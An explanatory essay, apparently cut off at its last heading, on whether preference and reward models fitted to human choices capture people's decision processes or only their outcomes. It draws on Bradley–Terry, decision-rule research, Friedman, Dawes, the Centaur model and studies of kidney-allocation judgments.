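# Do learned models of human preference capture how people decide, or only what they choose?

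## Preference models, decision rules and the two ways to test them

A preference model is fitted to the choices of a person or group and predicts which of two options they will prefer. Economists, health researchers and marketers have long built such models from surveys in which people choose between described alternatives. AI developers now rely on a version called a reward model, which scores an AI system's outputs, and they use the scores to train the system or to select among its outputs. In both settings, a model is usually judged by how well it predicts which option a person picked. Researchers disagree about whether that standard is enough, because a model can predict a person's choice without capturing how the person made it.

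### From choices to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, describes the basic training pipeline in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human comparisons between answers and fit a reward model to those comparisons. Finally, the language model generates many new answers, the reward model scores each one, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

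Human preference enters at the middle step. A labeller sees a prompt and two answers and marks one as better. Some projects also ask how much better, but most discard that rating, so each record holds only a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of an answer into a single number, r.

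The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects these numbers to choices. It assumes that every option has a hidden positive strength, and that the probability of preferring A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If each strength is written as e raised to the power r, this becomes:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that labellers will prefer A roughly 73 times in 100. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result because the formula uses only the difference between scores, so a raw score doesn't measure an absolute amount of quality.

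Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to minimise the average penalty across comparisons. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the observed choice. In the example, it is 0.31 if the labeller picked A and 1.31 if the labeller picked B. Minimising the average penalty tends to raise the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones.

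*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that economists know the same equation as the binary logit model of choice. It also warns that when the comparisons come from many labellers who disagree, the fitted score is a compromise rather than a neutral "human preference", and depends on whom the developers sampled and how they set up the fit.

### What the score leaves open

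This procedure does not record how the labeller decided. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, give an everyday example of why that might matter. A parent asks whether to take a promotion or keep more time for the children. One adviser recommends keeping the family time because being present is how you care for children. Another recommends the same because saying no now leaves you free for a bigger offer later. A dataset of choices would store the two recommendations as identical, yet the advisers would presumably disagree when the bigger offer arrived.

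Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, describe current preference-learning tools as "agnostic" about the processes behind the choices. That description seems right, and it doesn't imply that the tools are wrong. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into a probability, but it doesn't restrict how an option's attributes (features that can count for or against it, such as price, accuracy or length) combine into a score.

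### Five decision rules on one table

In psychology, a decision rule is the set of steps a person uses to turn attributes into a choice. We can define the main rules with an invented example in which someone compares two AI answers and rates each from 0 to 10 on three attributes. Each attribute has a weight, which is how much it matters to this person.

| Attribute | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
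| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Clarity | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Brevity | 1 | 3 | 4 |

All but two of the rules below follow the definitions in *Neural Underpinnings of Decision Strategy Selection* (Wichary and Smolen, 2016). The definition of tallying comes from *Performance of aging consumers in an e-commerce product choice task* (Rydzewska, Nielek and colleagues, 2024), and that of the threshold rule from *Measurements of Rationality*, a study of individual differences in decision strategies.

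| Decision rule | Steps | Choice here | Compensatory? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted adding | Multiply each rating by its weight, add up, take the larger total (35 against 37) | B | Yes |
| Tallying | Ignore the weights and count the attributes on which each option is better (1 against 2) | B | Yes |
| Take-the-best | Look at the most important attribute and choose the better option on it; go to the next attribute only if there is a tie (8 against 7) | A | No |
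| Threshold rule | Reject any option that misses a minimum on any attribute (here, at least 4 on each) | B | No |
| Elimination by aspects | Draw an attribute at random, heavier ones more often; drop options below its cutoff; repeat until one is left (cutoffs here: 8, 5 and 4) | A or B, half the time each | No |

A rule is compensatory if a strength on one attribute can make up for a weakness on another. If B's clarity and brevity rose to 10, someone using take-the-best would still choose A, because they stop at accuracy. Someone using the threshold rule would reject A for its brevity of 3, even if its accuracy were perfect. Weighted adding is compensatory. With the original ratings in the table, raising A's accuracy from 8 to 9 raises its total from 35 to 38, enough to beat B's 37. The tallier would still choose B after that change, because tallying counts only which answer is more accurate,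 not by how much.

Rydzewska and colleagues classify tallying as noncompensatory. Ettlin, Bröder and Henninger (2014), in *A new task format for investigating information search and organization*, classify a close relative, adding up the attributes with equal weights, as compensatory. Under the definition used here, tallying is compensatory, like weighted adding, because two small advantages can outweigh one disadvantage.

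Thresholds are also hard to classify, because people can use them inside a compensatory rule. Cousins and colleagues studied choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney, and drew on earlier interviews in which some people treated "number of dependents" as a yes-or-no matter. One of their simulated decision-makers gives a point to the patient who stands to gain more years of life, a point to any patient with dependents and a point to any patient who has waited more than six years, then compares the totals, with some random noise added. The cutoffs simplify the attributes, but the resulting points trade off freely.

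In the table, three of the five rules lead to B, so knowing only that a person chose B reveals very little about which rule they used. More varied cases help distinguish the rules. For example, Rydzewska and colleagues built a comparison of three washing machines in which weighted adding, tallying and take-the-best each lead to a different choice. But some rules can't always be distinguished by choices alone. Wichary and Smolen cite a result that take-the-best gives the same choices as weighted adding when each attribute has only two possible values and the weights fall steeply enough, as 4, 2, 1 do. Under those conditions, a linear score can reproduce the choices of a person who never added anything.

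### The outcome test and the process test

An outcome test checks whether a model predicts choices it was not fitted to. The researcher holds some comparisons back, fits the model to the rest, and counts how often it ranks the held-back pairs correctly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, lists two further criteria for reward models: calibration (when the model gives an option a 73% chance of being preferred, people should prefer it about 73% of the time) and how the AI system behaves after developers train it on the scores. A model fails this test if its predictions are wrong or badly calibrated, but not if it reaches correct predictions by a different process from the one people use.

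*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a typical benchmark for reward models, with 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the reward model must give its highest score to the one right answer among four, so random guessing would score 25%. The best model in the published ranking averaged 84.1 across six domains, but scored only 66.3 on following precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter. Malik and colleagues chose the right answers mostly by checking correctness rather than by relying on anyone's taste, because they regard preference labels as subjective. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model can recognise a good answer, which overlaps with predicting a particular person's choices but is not the same task.

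Good accuracy at predicting choices can also leave unclear which rule people used. In the experiment behind *Neural Signatures of Rational and Heuristic Choice Strategies*, weighted adding predicted 80% of participants' choices and take-the-best predicted 71.4%. But the two rules made opposite predictions on only 39% of the trials, where weighted adding was right about 60% of the time and take-the-best about 40%. Most of take-the-best's correct predictions came from trials on which both rules predicted the same choice. Cousins and colleagues found a similar problem in the first of their two kidney datasets, where an ordinary logistic model and their own model, which can learn thresholds, both averaged 90% accuracy on held-out choices.

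A process test checks whether the model's steps match evidence of how the person reached the choice. A model fails if that evidence contradicts its steps, even if it predicted every choice correctly. A model might also pass the test but mispredict choices, because its steps are right and its weights are wrong.

The evidence comes from process tracing, which records what happens during a decision. Researchers can track look-ups by hiding each cell of a table behind a box and logging which boxes the participant opens, in what order, and when they stop. An eye tracker records where the participant looks and for how long. Response time may reflect how hard the comparison was or how many steps it took. Participants can also talk through the decision aloud, and the researcher then analyses the transcript.

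Testing a model against these records requires a linking assumption, a statement of what a decision rule implies for something observable. Ettlin and colleagues give the standard assumptions for look-ups. A person using take-the-best should search attribute by attribute and stop at the first one that separates the options. In the table above, that means opening only the two accuracy boxes. A person who adds weighted ratings should open all six boxes, probably finishing one answer before starting the other. These predictions need care, because Ettlin and colleagues also report that people search more by attribute when the attributes are laid out in rows.

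Atun, de Gardelle and Usher (2026), in *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions*, show that the two tests can give different results. They simulated people choosing between job candidates rated on three attributes with weights 3, 2 and 1. One group computed a weighted average of the ratings. The other picked a single attribute at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and decided on that alone. The attribute weights estimated from the choices did not distinguish the two groups. The one-attribute group chose the better candidate less often (73% of the time), but a small change to its rule, skipping any attribute on which the candidates were too close, raised that to 83%, about the level of real participants.

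Atun and colleagues used response times to test the two rules among participants whose choices fitted both. If people decide on one attribute, they should be faster when the candidates differ by a lot, in either direction, on the separate attributes. If they average the attributes, these large differences can cancel, and only the overall gap should affect speed. The study found no speed-up from large differences on the separate attributes, so the one-attribute rule fitted these participants' choices but not their response times. This conclusion depends on a linking assumption, a particular model of how evidence determines response time.

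What would it take to put a reward model through a process test? As it stands, it has nothing to fail. Jarecki, Tan and Jenny (2020), in *A framework for building cognitive process models*, require a process model to make testable predictions about intermediate stages as well as about final choices, and they note that machine-learning tools need no such predictions. Where the line falls is less settled than it sounds: when they asked 62 researchers to say which of 116 well-known cognitive models were process models, agreement was poor. Still, the basic point holds. A reward model becomes open to a process test only when somebody reads its scoring as a description of what the person did. (The "process reward models" in Lambert's book are a different thing: they score the steps of an AI system's reasoning, not the steps of a human decision.)

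### Three views of what matters

Some people think a preference model only needs to predict choices accurately. Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry form a useful approximation that often works well, and it's not obvious what more someone would need to rank a thousand candidate answers quickly. Psychologists call models held to this standard "as-if" models, meaning that people choose as if they were computing the formula, whatever they are really doing. Even Cousins and colleagues, who want more than this, grant that accurate prediction may be enough for applications such as online recommender systems.

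Others think the model should follow the person's own reasoning, at least where the stakes are high. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, criticise several projects for fitting linear models to people's moral choices without testing whether people decide linearly, although many people described threshold rules when interviewed. But they want an AI to match how its user would reason "given sufficient time and information". A log of where a tired person looked may be poor evidence of that idealised process.

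The last view holds that neither choices nor process records fix a person's preferences without further assumptions. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, prove a version of this for choices. Suppose someone wants an automated rule not to harm a protected group disproportionately. What that priority requires in one case depends on what the rule does in all the others, so a question about a single case can't capture it. Flanigan and Si show that no learner can identify the strongest priorities of this sort from pairwise comparisons of single cases, even if it knows in advance that such priorities might exist. Their proof doesn't cover look-ups or gaze, but interpreting those data also requires linking assumptions.

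## The view that predicting choices is enough

### The billiard player

The economist Milton Friedman gave this view its best-known defence in 1953. He argued that you could predict an expert billiard player's shots very well by assuming that the player knows the equations for the best path of each ball, measures the angles by eye and does the sums in an instant. No player does this, and a player asked to explain a shot might say that they just figure it out. Friedman thought such an answer had no bearing on the hypothesis, which is only that experts shoot as if they had done the calculation.

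Friedman's argument was mainly about the theory of the firm. Economists assume that firms maximise expected profit, although managers don't solve the economists' equations and often describe their pricing quite differently. He thought economists should judge the assumption by its predictions, considering how accurate the best rival theory is and what resources it would take to use a better one.

Friedman gave two reasons for trusting a theory that predicts behaviour without describing how people decide, and only the second applies to preference models. The first was selection. A billiards player who couldn't find roughly the shots that the equations give wouldn't be an expert, and a firm that strayed far from maximising profit would tend to go out of business. People who prefer the wordier of two chatbot answers face no comparable selection. The second reason was the theory's record, since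 economists had applied it many times and its predictions had kept holding up. Trust in a preference model therefore depends heavily on how varied its record is.

Friedman thought a theory must include a statement of the circumstances in which it works. His example was the formula for the distance an object falls, s = ½gt², which is exact only in a vacuum. It works for a ball dropped from a roof but fails badly for a feather, or for a ball dropped from 30,000 feet. He therefore saw no point in asking whether air pressure is "close enough" to zero in general.

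### Economics without minds

In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer went further than Friedman, who held that false assumptions about mental steps don't count against a theory. They argue that economic theories make no claims about mental steps at all. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016), Dietrich and List break this position into several parts, including the claims that only choices count as evidence for or against an economic theory and that two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory.

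A 2006 Econlib post illustrates the sensible part of this view with an analogy. If someone claimed that a study of cats had refuted a theorem about prime numbers, we could dismiss the claim without reading the study, because the two subjects are unrelated. Gul and Pesendorfer think brain scans are about as irrelevant to models of choice.

The main argument in "The Case for Mindless Economics" concerns theories inspired by evidence from outside choice, such as a record of where people look. If such a theory predicts different choices from the existing one, economists can test it on choices, and the evidence that inspired it no longer matters. If it predicts the same choices, the change is empty. The paper says that "the testable implications of a theory are its content", a line the economist Noah Smith quotes in *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), a post on the blog Noahpinion.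 Applied to a reward model, the argument would be that if it matters whether a labeller used take-the-best or weighted adding, the two rules must lead to different choices on some pairs of answers, and researchers can collect choices on those pairs.

Smith objects that evidence other than choices can improve predictions of choices. His example is the stock market. Prices move in ways that could reflect changes in investors' appetite for risk or mistakes in their expectations, and price data alone can't separate these explanations. Surveys of investors' expectations might. If the surveys also helped to forecast prices, an economist who ignored them would predict worse. Dietrich and List object to inferring what a theory is about from the kind of evidence used to test it. Palaeontologists have only fossils and rocks as evidence, but their theories are about animals. Similarly, a theory that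 researchers can test only on choices might still be about minds.

Gul and Pesendorfer could accept much of this and say that economists have narrower interests. That seems a reasonable decision about what to study, but it gives no one else a reason to do the same. The dilemma also assumes that someone can collect the choices on which two theories differ, but AI developers usually fit a reward model to a fixed set of comparisons. The pairs that would separate two candidate models may not exist until a later AI system produces them.

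### Hoffman's clinicians

Psychologists reached a similar position by trying to model experts. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, Hoffman (1960) tried to describe how people combine information about a person into a judgment. In one task, judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information about each. Hoffman then found the weighted sum of the nine that best matched each judge's ratings. For one judge, the correlation was 0.948. When that judge repeated the task days later, the judge's consistency was only 0.876, so the weighted sum left almost nothing to explain apart from the judge's inconsistency. For a second judge, about 18% of the variation remained unexplained after Hoffman allowed for inconsistency.

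Hoffman also asked the judges to divide 100 points among the pieces of information according to how much each had mattered. The second judge's points agreed well with the fitted weights, but the first judge's agreed less well, even though the formula predicted the first judge's judgments almost perfectly.

In another case, a psychologist rated people's sociability from eight personality scores and gave a long account of the method, in which some scores counted only in pairs, and only when both were extreme. Hoffman built a model to match this account, with products of scores and extra emphasis on extreme values. Its predictions correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, while those of a plain weighted sum correlated 0.91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, but he called such generalisations perhaps "reckless" because he had a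 sample of one.

Hoffman denied that these results show the judges were adding up weighted scores in their heads, even when prediction is perfect. He pointed out that X + Y and the square root of X² + Y² + 2XY are equal whenever X + Y is positive, so someone who adds and someone who squares, sums and takes a root would give identical judgments. His word "paramorphic" comes from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, that of calcium carbonate, but different crystal structures. Hoffman thought a model of judgment was like the chemical formula, correct at its own level but not a description of the structure underneath. He was content with that, because he didn't think a scientific model has to resemble what goes on inside the person.

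### Why wrong weights predict well

Weighted sums do well for a mathematical reason that has little to do with psychology. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) summarises five datasets that Dawes and Bernard Corrigan reviewed in 1974. In each, people predicted an outcome from several pieces of information. Dawes and Corrigan compared these predictions with those of three kinds of weighted sum: one fitted to the people's own predictions, one with random weights and one with equal weights. The random weights kept the right direction (a higher test score always counted in a student's favour), but their sizes came from 10,000 random draws. The table gives average correlations with the true outcome.

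| Task | Human judges | Linear model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Value of an ellipse | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

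The models of the judges beat the judges every time. Earlier researchers, including Dawes, had attributed this to the models extracting the judges' sound policies and removing their inconsistency. But random weights did about as well as the judges' own, so the policies can't have contributed much beyond the direction of each weight. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that good prediction consists of choosing the right variables and then adding them up.

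In the ellipse task, the experimenters gave each ellipse a value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and summing the three products. The true rule contained only interactions, yet a plain sum of the three attributes with equal weights still correlated 0.97 with it. Dawes explains that linear models work when more of each attribute is better regardless of the others. The true relationship only has to be close to linear.

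These are correlations with outcomes, whereas a preference model has to predict choices, but the same mathematics applies. Suppose each option has three independent, normally distributed attributes on a common scale. A person weights them 3, 2 and 1, and a model weights them equally. The correlation between the two scores is:

(3×1 + 2×1 + 1×1) / (√14 × √3) = 6 / 6.48 ≈ 0.926

The square roots are the lengths of the two sets of weights, treated as arrows in three-dimensional space. To see how often the person and the model choose the same option from a pair, subtract one option's attributes from the other's. The result is another arrow, equally likely to point in any direction. Each set of weights divides space with a flat plane: on one side the first option wins, on the other side the second. The person and the model disagree only when the arrow lands between their two planes, which meet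 at an angle of arccos(0.926), or about 22 degrees. So the share of pairs on which they agree is:

1 − arccos(0.926)/π ≈ 0.88

Wrong weights therefore often do little harm, because most of the disagreements involve options the person values almost equally. A person who let the model choose would get about 93% of the improvement over random picking that their own weights would give. That may be enough for a recommender system.

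The same numbers also make high agreement weak evidence about the weights. A model that looks only at the first attribute, and so behaves like take-the-best, would agree with this person on 80% of pairs. A model with the weights backwards, at 1, 2 and 3, would agree on 75%. Noise in real choices narrows these gaps. If the person reversed a random fifth of their choices, a model with exactly the right weights would score 80% and the equal-weights model about 73%. A thousand held-out comparisons would be enough to detect that difference, but only if someone had also fitted the better model, because an accuracy of 73% alone wouldn't reveal a problem.

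How well a model with the wrong weights predicts choices depends on which options people face. Dawes notes that X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80 when X and Y are unrelated, and that the general result holds as long as attributes aren't negatively correlated. If X and Y correlate at −0.5, the correlation between the two scores drops to 0.5 and they rank only two pairs in three the same way. At −0.8, they rank only half the pairs the same way, as would be expected by chance. Negative correlations are common once someone has thrown out the options that are worse on everything. Dawes describes how two researchers helped the Denver police choose a bullet by giving equal weight to stopping power, serious injury and harm to bystanders. For all but eight of the bullets, some other bullet was better on both stopping power and harm. Any sensible weights would have led to one of those eight, but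 which one depended on the weights. A choice between two good AI answers, one thorough and one brief, is probably more like choosing among the eight than among all the bullets.

### Centaur

Predictive models of human choice have since become far larger. In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues reported in *Science* on what was then the largest experiment on choices between gambles, and used neural networks to search the results for better theories of risky choice. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) covered a wider range of tasks in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They collected 160 psychology experiments, including choices between options described by attributes and tests of memory and learning, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants. They wrote each experiment out as text, trained Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the participants'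 responses, and named the result Centaur.

Binz and colleagues scored Centaur with the same penalty that developers use to train reward models, so lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
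| Choice among three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

A penalty of 0.44 corresponds to giving the participant's actual response a probability of about 64%, against 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat those models in all but one experiment. The new tasks differ from the training data to varying degrees. The changed cover story replaced spaceships with magic carpets, and the training data already contained tasks with two slot machines and with more than three. Logical reasoning is further from the training data, because Binz and colleagues deliberately excluded all such studies. Centaur's uncertainty about a choice also tracked people's response times more closely than the specialised models' uncertainty did, although Centaur was trained only on choices.

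Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Several critics accept its predictions but reject that description. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a category error because Centaur proposes no mental mechanisms and the same method could fit behaviour that has nothing to do with human thought. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that comparing outputs alone could rate a system that thinks and one that doesn't as equivalent. According to *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026), Centaur has only one task, not 160, which is to read the start of a story about somebody in an experiment and continue it. The paper treats this criticism as compatible with celebrating how well Centaur does that task.

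None of this should trouble Gul and Pesendorfer, who would be happy with a model of behaviour that leaves out the mind. The criticisms that matter more for the outcome test concern the predictions themselves. Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from input that includes that participant's real earlier choices, so it might do well just by picking up habits, such as a tendency to keep pressing the same button. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) states the strongest form of this suspicion: past choices already carry all the available information about the next one, so a model could ignore the instructions, the options and the feedback and predict just as well. In 2025, two groups of researchers tested versions of this by cutting parts of the text or replacing the instructions with misleading ones. Each group covered only four experiments, and neither separated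 the meaning of the text from its layout, so the question was still open.

Letting Centaur play through a whole experiment, with its own choices fed back in place of a person's, is a harder test than having it predict one step from a person's real history. Binz and colleagues ran this test on the horizon task, a slot-machine game that measures how people explore. Centaur's average reward was 54.1, close to the human 52.8, and it explored to a similar degree. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that Centaur predicted choices well on tasks from its training data, but when it generated its own choices, it struggled to reproduce the patterns those tasks are meant to measure, including the one in the horizon task. On a card-sorting test outside the training data, a specialised model also predicted people better than Centaur did. The two papers disagree about the horizon task, but someone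 who cares only about behaviour should still want both kinds of test.

In 2026, researchers increasingly asked where such models can be trusted. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) describes a successor to Centaur that predicts human behaviour better on types of task it was not trained on, though both models still do worse on these than on familiar types. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used Centaur's simulated choices to search for theories of how people weigh several attributes, and found that theories discovered this way can hold for real people. The study stayed close to Centaur's training data, which included such choices with yes-or-no attributes but not with graded ones. The paper lists distance from the training data as one condition for returning to human participants.

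That study also weakens the contrast between prediction and explanation. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes another way to connect them, in which researchers refine a simple, readable model of one task until it predicts nearly as well as Centaur. They use Centaur to measure how much there is to explain. A defender of the outcome test can welcome this, because researchers still choose between readable models by how well they predict.

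### What a good score covers

Reward-model benchmarks apply Friedman's standard to AI. RewardBench 2, for example, does not test how a reward model arrives at its scores. Suppose one reward model detects errors in a proof, and another scores proofs by length, which works because correct proofs in the test set tend to be longer. If both rank the answers the same way, they get the same mark. That might be fine for a developer choosing among answers much like those in the benchmark.

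Defenders can keep their view and still agree that an accurate model may have the wrong weights or the wrong rule; Hoffman accepted this from the start. They can also accept Friedman's point about the feather, that a test score justifies relying on the model only for the kinds of case in the test. Even within RewardBench 2, the top model's overall average was a poor guide to how it handled precise instructions. This limit matters more for reward models than for most models of choice, because developers use a reward model's scores to change the answers it will score next.

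Defenders of this view can reply that developers should collect more choices, on more varied cases and especially on pairs where rival models disagree, rather than study how people think. That works when someone can list the new cases in advance and people can judge them at a reasonable cost. Otherwise, a developer has to extrapolate, and when several models predict the old cases equally well, their accuracy doesn't settle which one to use.

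## The view that a model should follow the person's own reasoning

When several models predict someone's past choices equally well, one option is to prefer the one that matches how the person reasons. A team of philosophers and computer scientists, many of them at Duke University, has defended this option in detail, using the example of choosing which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The team interviewed people about such choices, designed a type of model to fit the rules those people described, and argued that AI developers need models like it where the stakes are high.

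### Checking a model when nobody knows the right answer

Cousins and colleagues argue that in areas with no "ground truth", validating a model requires its user to understand and evaluate how it decides. Kidney allocation is one such area, because nothing that happens later shows which of two patients should have received the kidney. Dawes, by contrast, could compare a formula's predictions with students' later grades.

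That seems too strong as stated, because a researcher can hold back some of a person's choices and test whether a model predicts them. But those choices are a weaker standard than grades, since the person may have made some of them by mistake. Suppose a model favours a patient who has waited nine years, and the person chose the other patient. This counts against the model in an outcome test. If the person could see that the wait had tipped the model's decision, they might admit that they had overlooked it, or reply that they had noticed it and didn't care. The first answer would be a reason to keep the model and the second a reason to change it, but the accuracy score would be the same.

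In their 2026 position paper, Keswani and colleagues add an argument about delegation. They imagine a doctor whose hospital requires AI to allocate kidneys on the doctor's behalf. The doctor might want a system that decides as they would when "calm and rested", even if a system with an unfamiliar method made similar decisions. Keswani and colleagues claim only that some people may not trust any other kind of AI to act for them, not that this kind is always best.

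Some of the evidence they cite supports this. Chanda and colleagues found in 2024 that dermatologists trusted a melanoma-diagnosis AI more when its explanations overlapped more with their own. Borders and colleagues found in 2025 that military medics would hand triage decisions to a colleague who accepted somewhat more or less personal risk than they did. But medics who ignored group membership were often unwilling to hand decisions to someone who put their own group first. So people may mostly want to rule out reasoning that relies on something they think shouldn't count, and may not need a close match to their own.

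### What the survey measured

Keswani and colleagues also surveyed 150 people in the US, and dropped eight who had answered unusually quickly or slowly. Participants read about three kinds of AI. A "Process-Hidden" AI can't accurately explain its decisions. A "Machine-Reasoning" AI can explain them, but its reasoning is very different from the participant's own and may feel foreign. A "Human-Reasoning" AI can also explain them, and its reasoning mirrors that of "a thoughtful, informed person". The researchers told participants to assume that all three were equally accurate.

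About 87% of participants could imagine a situation in which they would prefer the Human-Reasoning AI, but one imagined situation was enough for them to say yes. Their answers about 16 specific uses are more informative. A statistically significant majority preferred the Human-Reasoning AI for five uses, including advice on moral dilemmas, medical allocation, bail decisions and military targeting. Participants leaned towards the Machine-Reasoning AI for fixing software errors, assessing investment risk and flagging credit card fraud. The descriptions probably favoured the Human-Reasoning AI, since few people would object to reasoning described as thoughtful and informed. That AI also mirrors a thoughtful person in general rather than the participant, so these answers are only indirect evidence that people want an AI to think as they do.

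In a later question that tests this view more directly, participants ranked six systems for making a self-driving car's life-and-death decisions, and again for allocating kidneys. This time they were told that all six matched, equally well, the decisions they would make with enough time and information. Two of the systems were easy to understand and impossible to modify, and differed only in whether their reasoning resembled the participant's. The one that resembled it came second overall. The other finished outside the top three, behind a machine-reasoning system that users could modify. People therefore still valued the resemblance when predictions and clarity were equal.

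Participants rated, from 0 to 5, how much each of five qualities would increase their trust in an AI. The rating for deciding "in a similar way to how you would" was 0.37 higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones, the smallest rise of the five. The rating for clear explanations rose by 0.80. The rating for correcting errors or biases the participant would be prone to rose by 0.76, and people who want that correction don't want an AI to copy how they decide now.

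### Twenty people on who should get a kidney

The survey recorded what people want from an AI. To study how people decide, the team turned to interviews. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public. They asked each participant to imagine sitting on a hospital committee designing rules for kidney allocation. Participants said which facts about a patient should count, then chose between the two patients in each of three pairs and explained their choices.

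The interviewers built each participant's first pair around two attributes the participant had called relevant, one favouring each patient. The other two pairs were the same for everyone, and the researchers chose them because people in an earlier study had often changed their answers to them. The interviewees were also split on these pairs, with 14 of the 20 choosing patient A in one and 12 in the other.

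Ten participants used thresholds or treated an attribute non-linearly in some other way. Several considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. One of them said that a child losing a parent and two children losing a parent both involve enormous suffering, and didn't want to weigh one against the other. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.

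Participants combined the attributes in different ways. One compared years of life gained and considered dependents only if the two patients were close on years. Another gave each patient one point per advantage, three for patient A and two for patient B, then added that dependents and years of life should weigh more. A third gave waiting time more weight for one pair of patients than for another because the first pair were more alike in other respects. When the interviewers described five decision strategies, many participants said that weighting the attributes was closest to what they had done. They could say which attributes weighed more, but not by how much.

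A model can't follow a person's reasoning if the person hasn't settled on it. Four participants changed their minds during the interview about whether an attribute mattered, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgments. One participant who worried that AI systems "don't have my thought process" had changed their view on dependents when asked for reasons, and was one of two whose strategy didn't seem consistent from pair to pair.

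These interviews are good evidence that people describe rules that a plain weighted sum would miss, but weaker evidence of how common each rule is or whether people follow it. The researchers had only three choices per person to compare with the explanations, and people can describe their own decisions inaccurately.

### A curve for each attribute

Cousins and colleagues designed a model with room for the thresholds that interviewees described. It works in two stages. First, an editing function turns each attribute of each patient into a number of points. The model learns a separate editing function for each attribute from one person's choices. Second, a fixed rule adds up the points, subtracts one patient's total from the other's, and converts the difference into a probability:

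P(A over B) = σ([h₁(a₁) − h₁(b₁)] + [h₂(a₂) − h₂(b₂)] + …)

Here a₁ and b₁ are the two patients' values on the first attribute, h₁ is the editing function for that attribute, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If σ is the logistic curve, as is usual, this is the Bradley–Terry model with each patient's score split into one part per attribute.

Suppose someone's editing function gives 0, 1.2 and 1.3 points for zero, one and two dependents, and 0, 0.5 and 1 points for one, two and three decades of life gained. Patient A has two dependents and would gain one decade. Patient B has one dependent and would gain two. A is ahead by 0.1 on dependents and behind by 0.5 on life gained, for a total of −0.4, so the model gives A a 40% chance of being chosen. If B had no dependents, A would be ahead by 1.3 on dependents and its chance would rise to 69%. Ordinary logistic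 regression adds the same number of points for each additional dependent, so it can't represent a first dependent counting much more than a second.

In an extended version, one attribute can determine how the model edits the others. For example, life gained might earn points only for patients without dependents. To keep the curves sensible, Cousins and colleagues required each one to rise throughout or fall throughout.

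They also derived the formula from axioms, which are conditions on how someone's choice probabilities fit together:

1. Presenting the two options in the opposite order makes no difference.
2. The chance of choosing A over C depends only on the chances of choosing A over B and B over C, and changes smoothly with them.
3. For any option and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, some other option exists against which the first would win with that probability.
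4. If you change two attributes of an option, the effect of both changes together follows from the effect of each one alone.
5. A weaker version of the fourth axiom allows exceptions for chosen attributes, which may alter how the others count.

The first three axioms imply that each option has a score and that only the difference between scores matters. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each gap is 1 on the logistic scale, so the gap between A and C is 2 and A beats C 88% of the time. The fourth axiom splits the score into one part per attribute, and the fifth gives the extended version. The axioms don't require the curve that converts score differences into probabilities to be logistic. To get a logistic curve, Cousins and colleagues also assume that introducing more options leaves the relative chances of any two unchanged.

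The derivation is better evidence about how a consistent person would choose than about how people do choose. Cousins and colleagues present the first three axioms as properties that many would find desirable, and the third can't hold exactly in their own data. In the first dataset, each patient had four attributes with three possible values each, which allows only 81 different patients and so only a limited set of probabilities. The third axiom also fails for anyone who reduces every attribute to yes or no, since their scores can take only a few values. The formula can still fit such people, but the theorem doesn't explain why it should.

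### What the accuracy figures can and can't show

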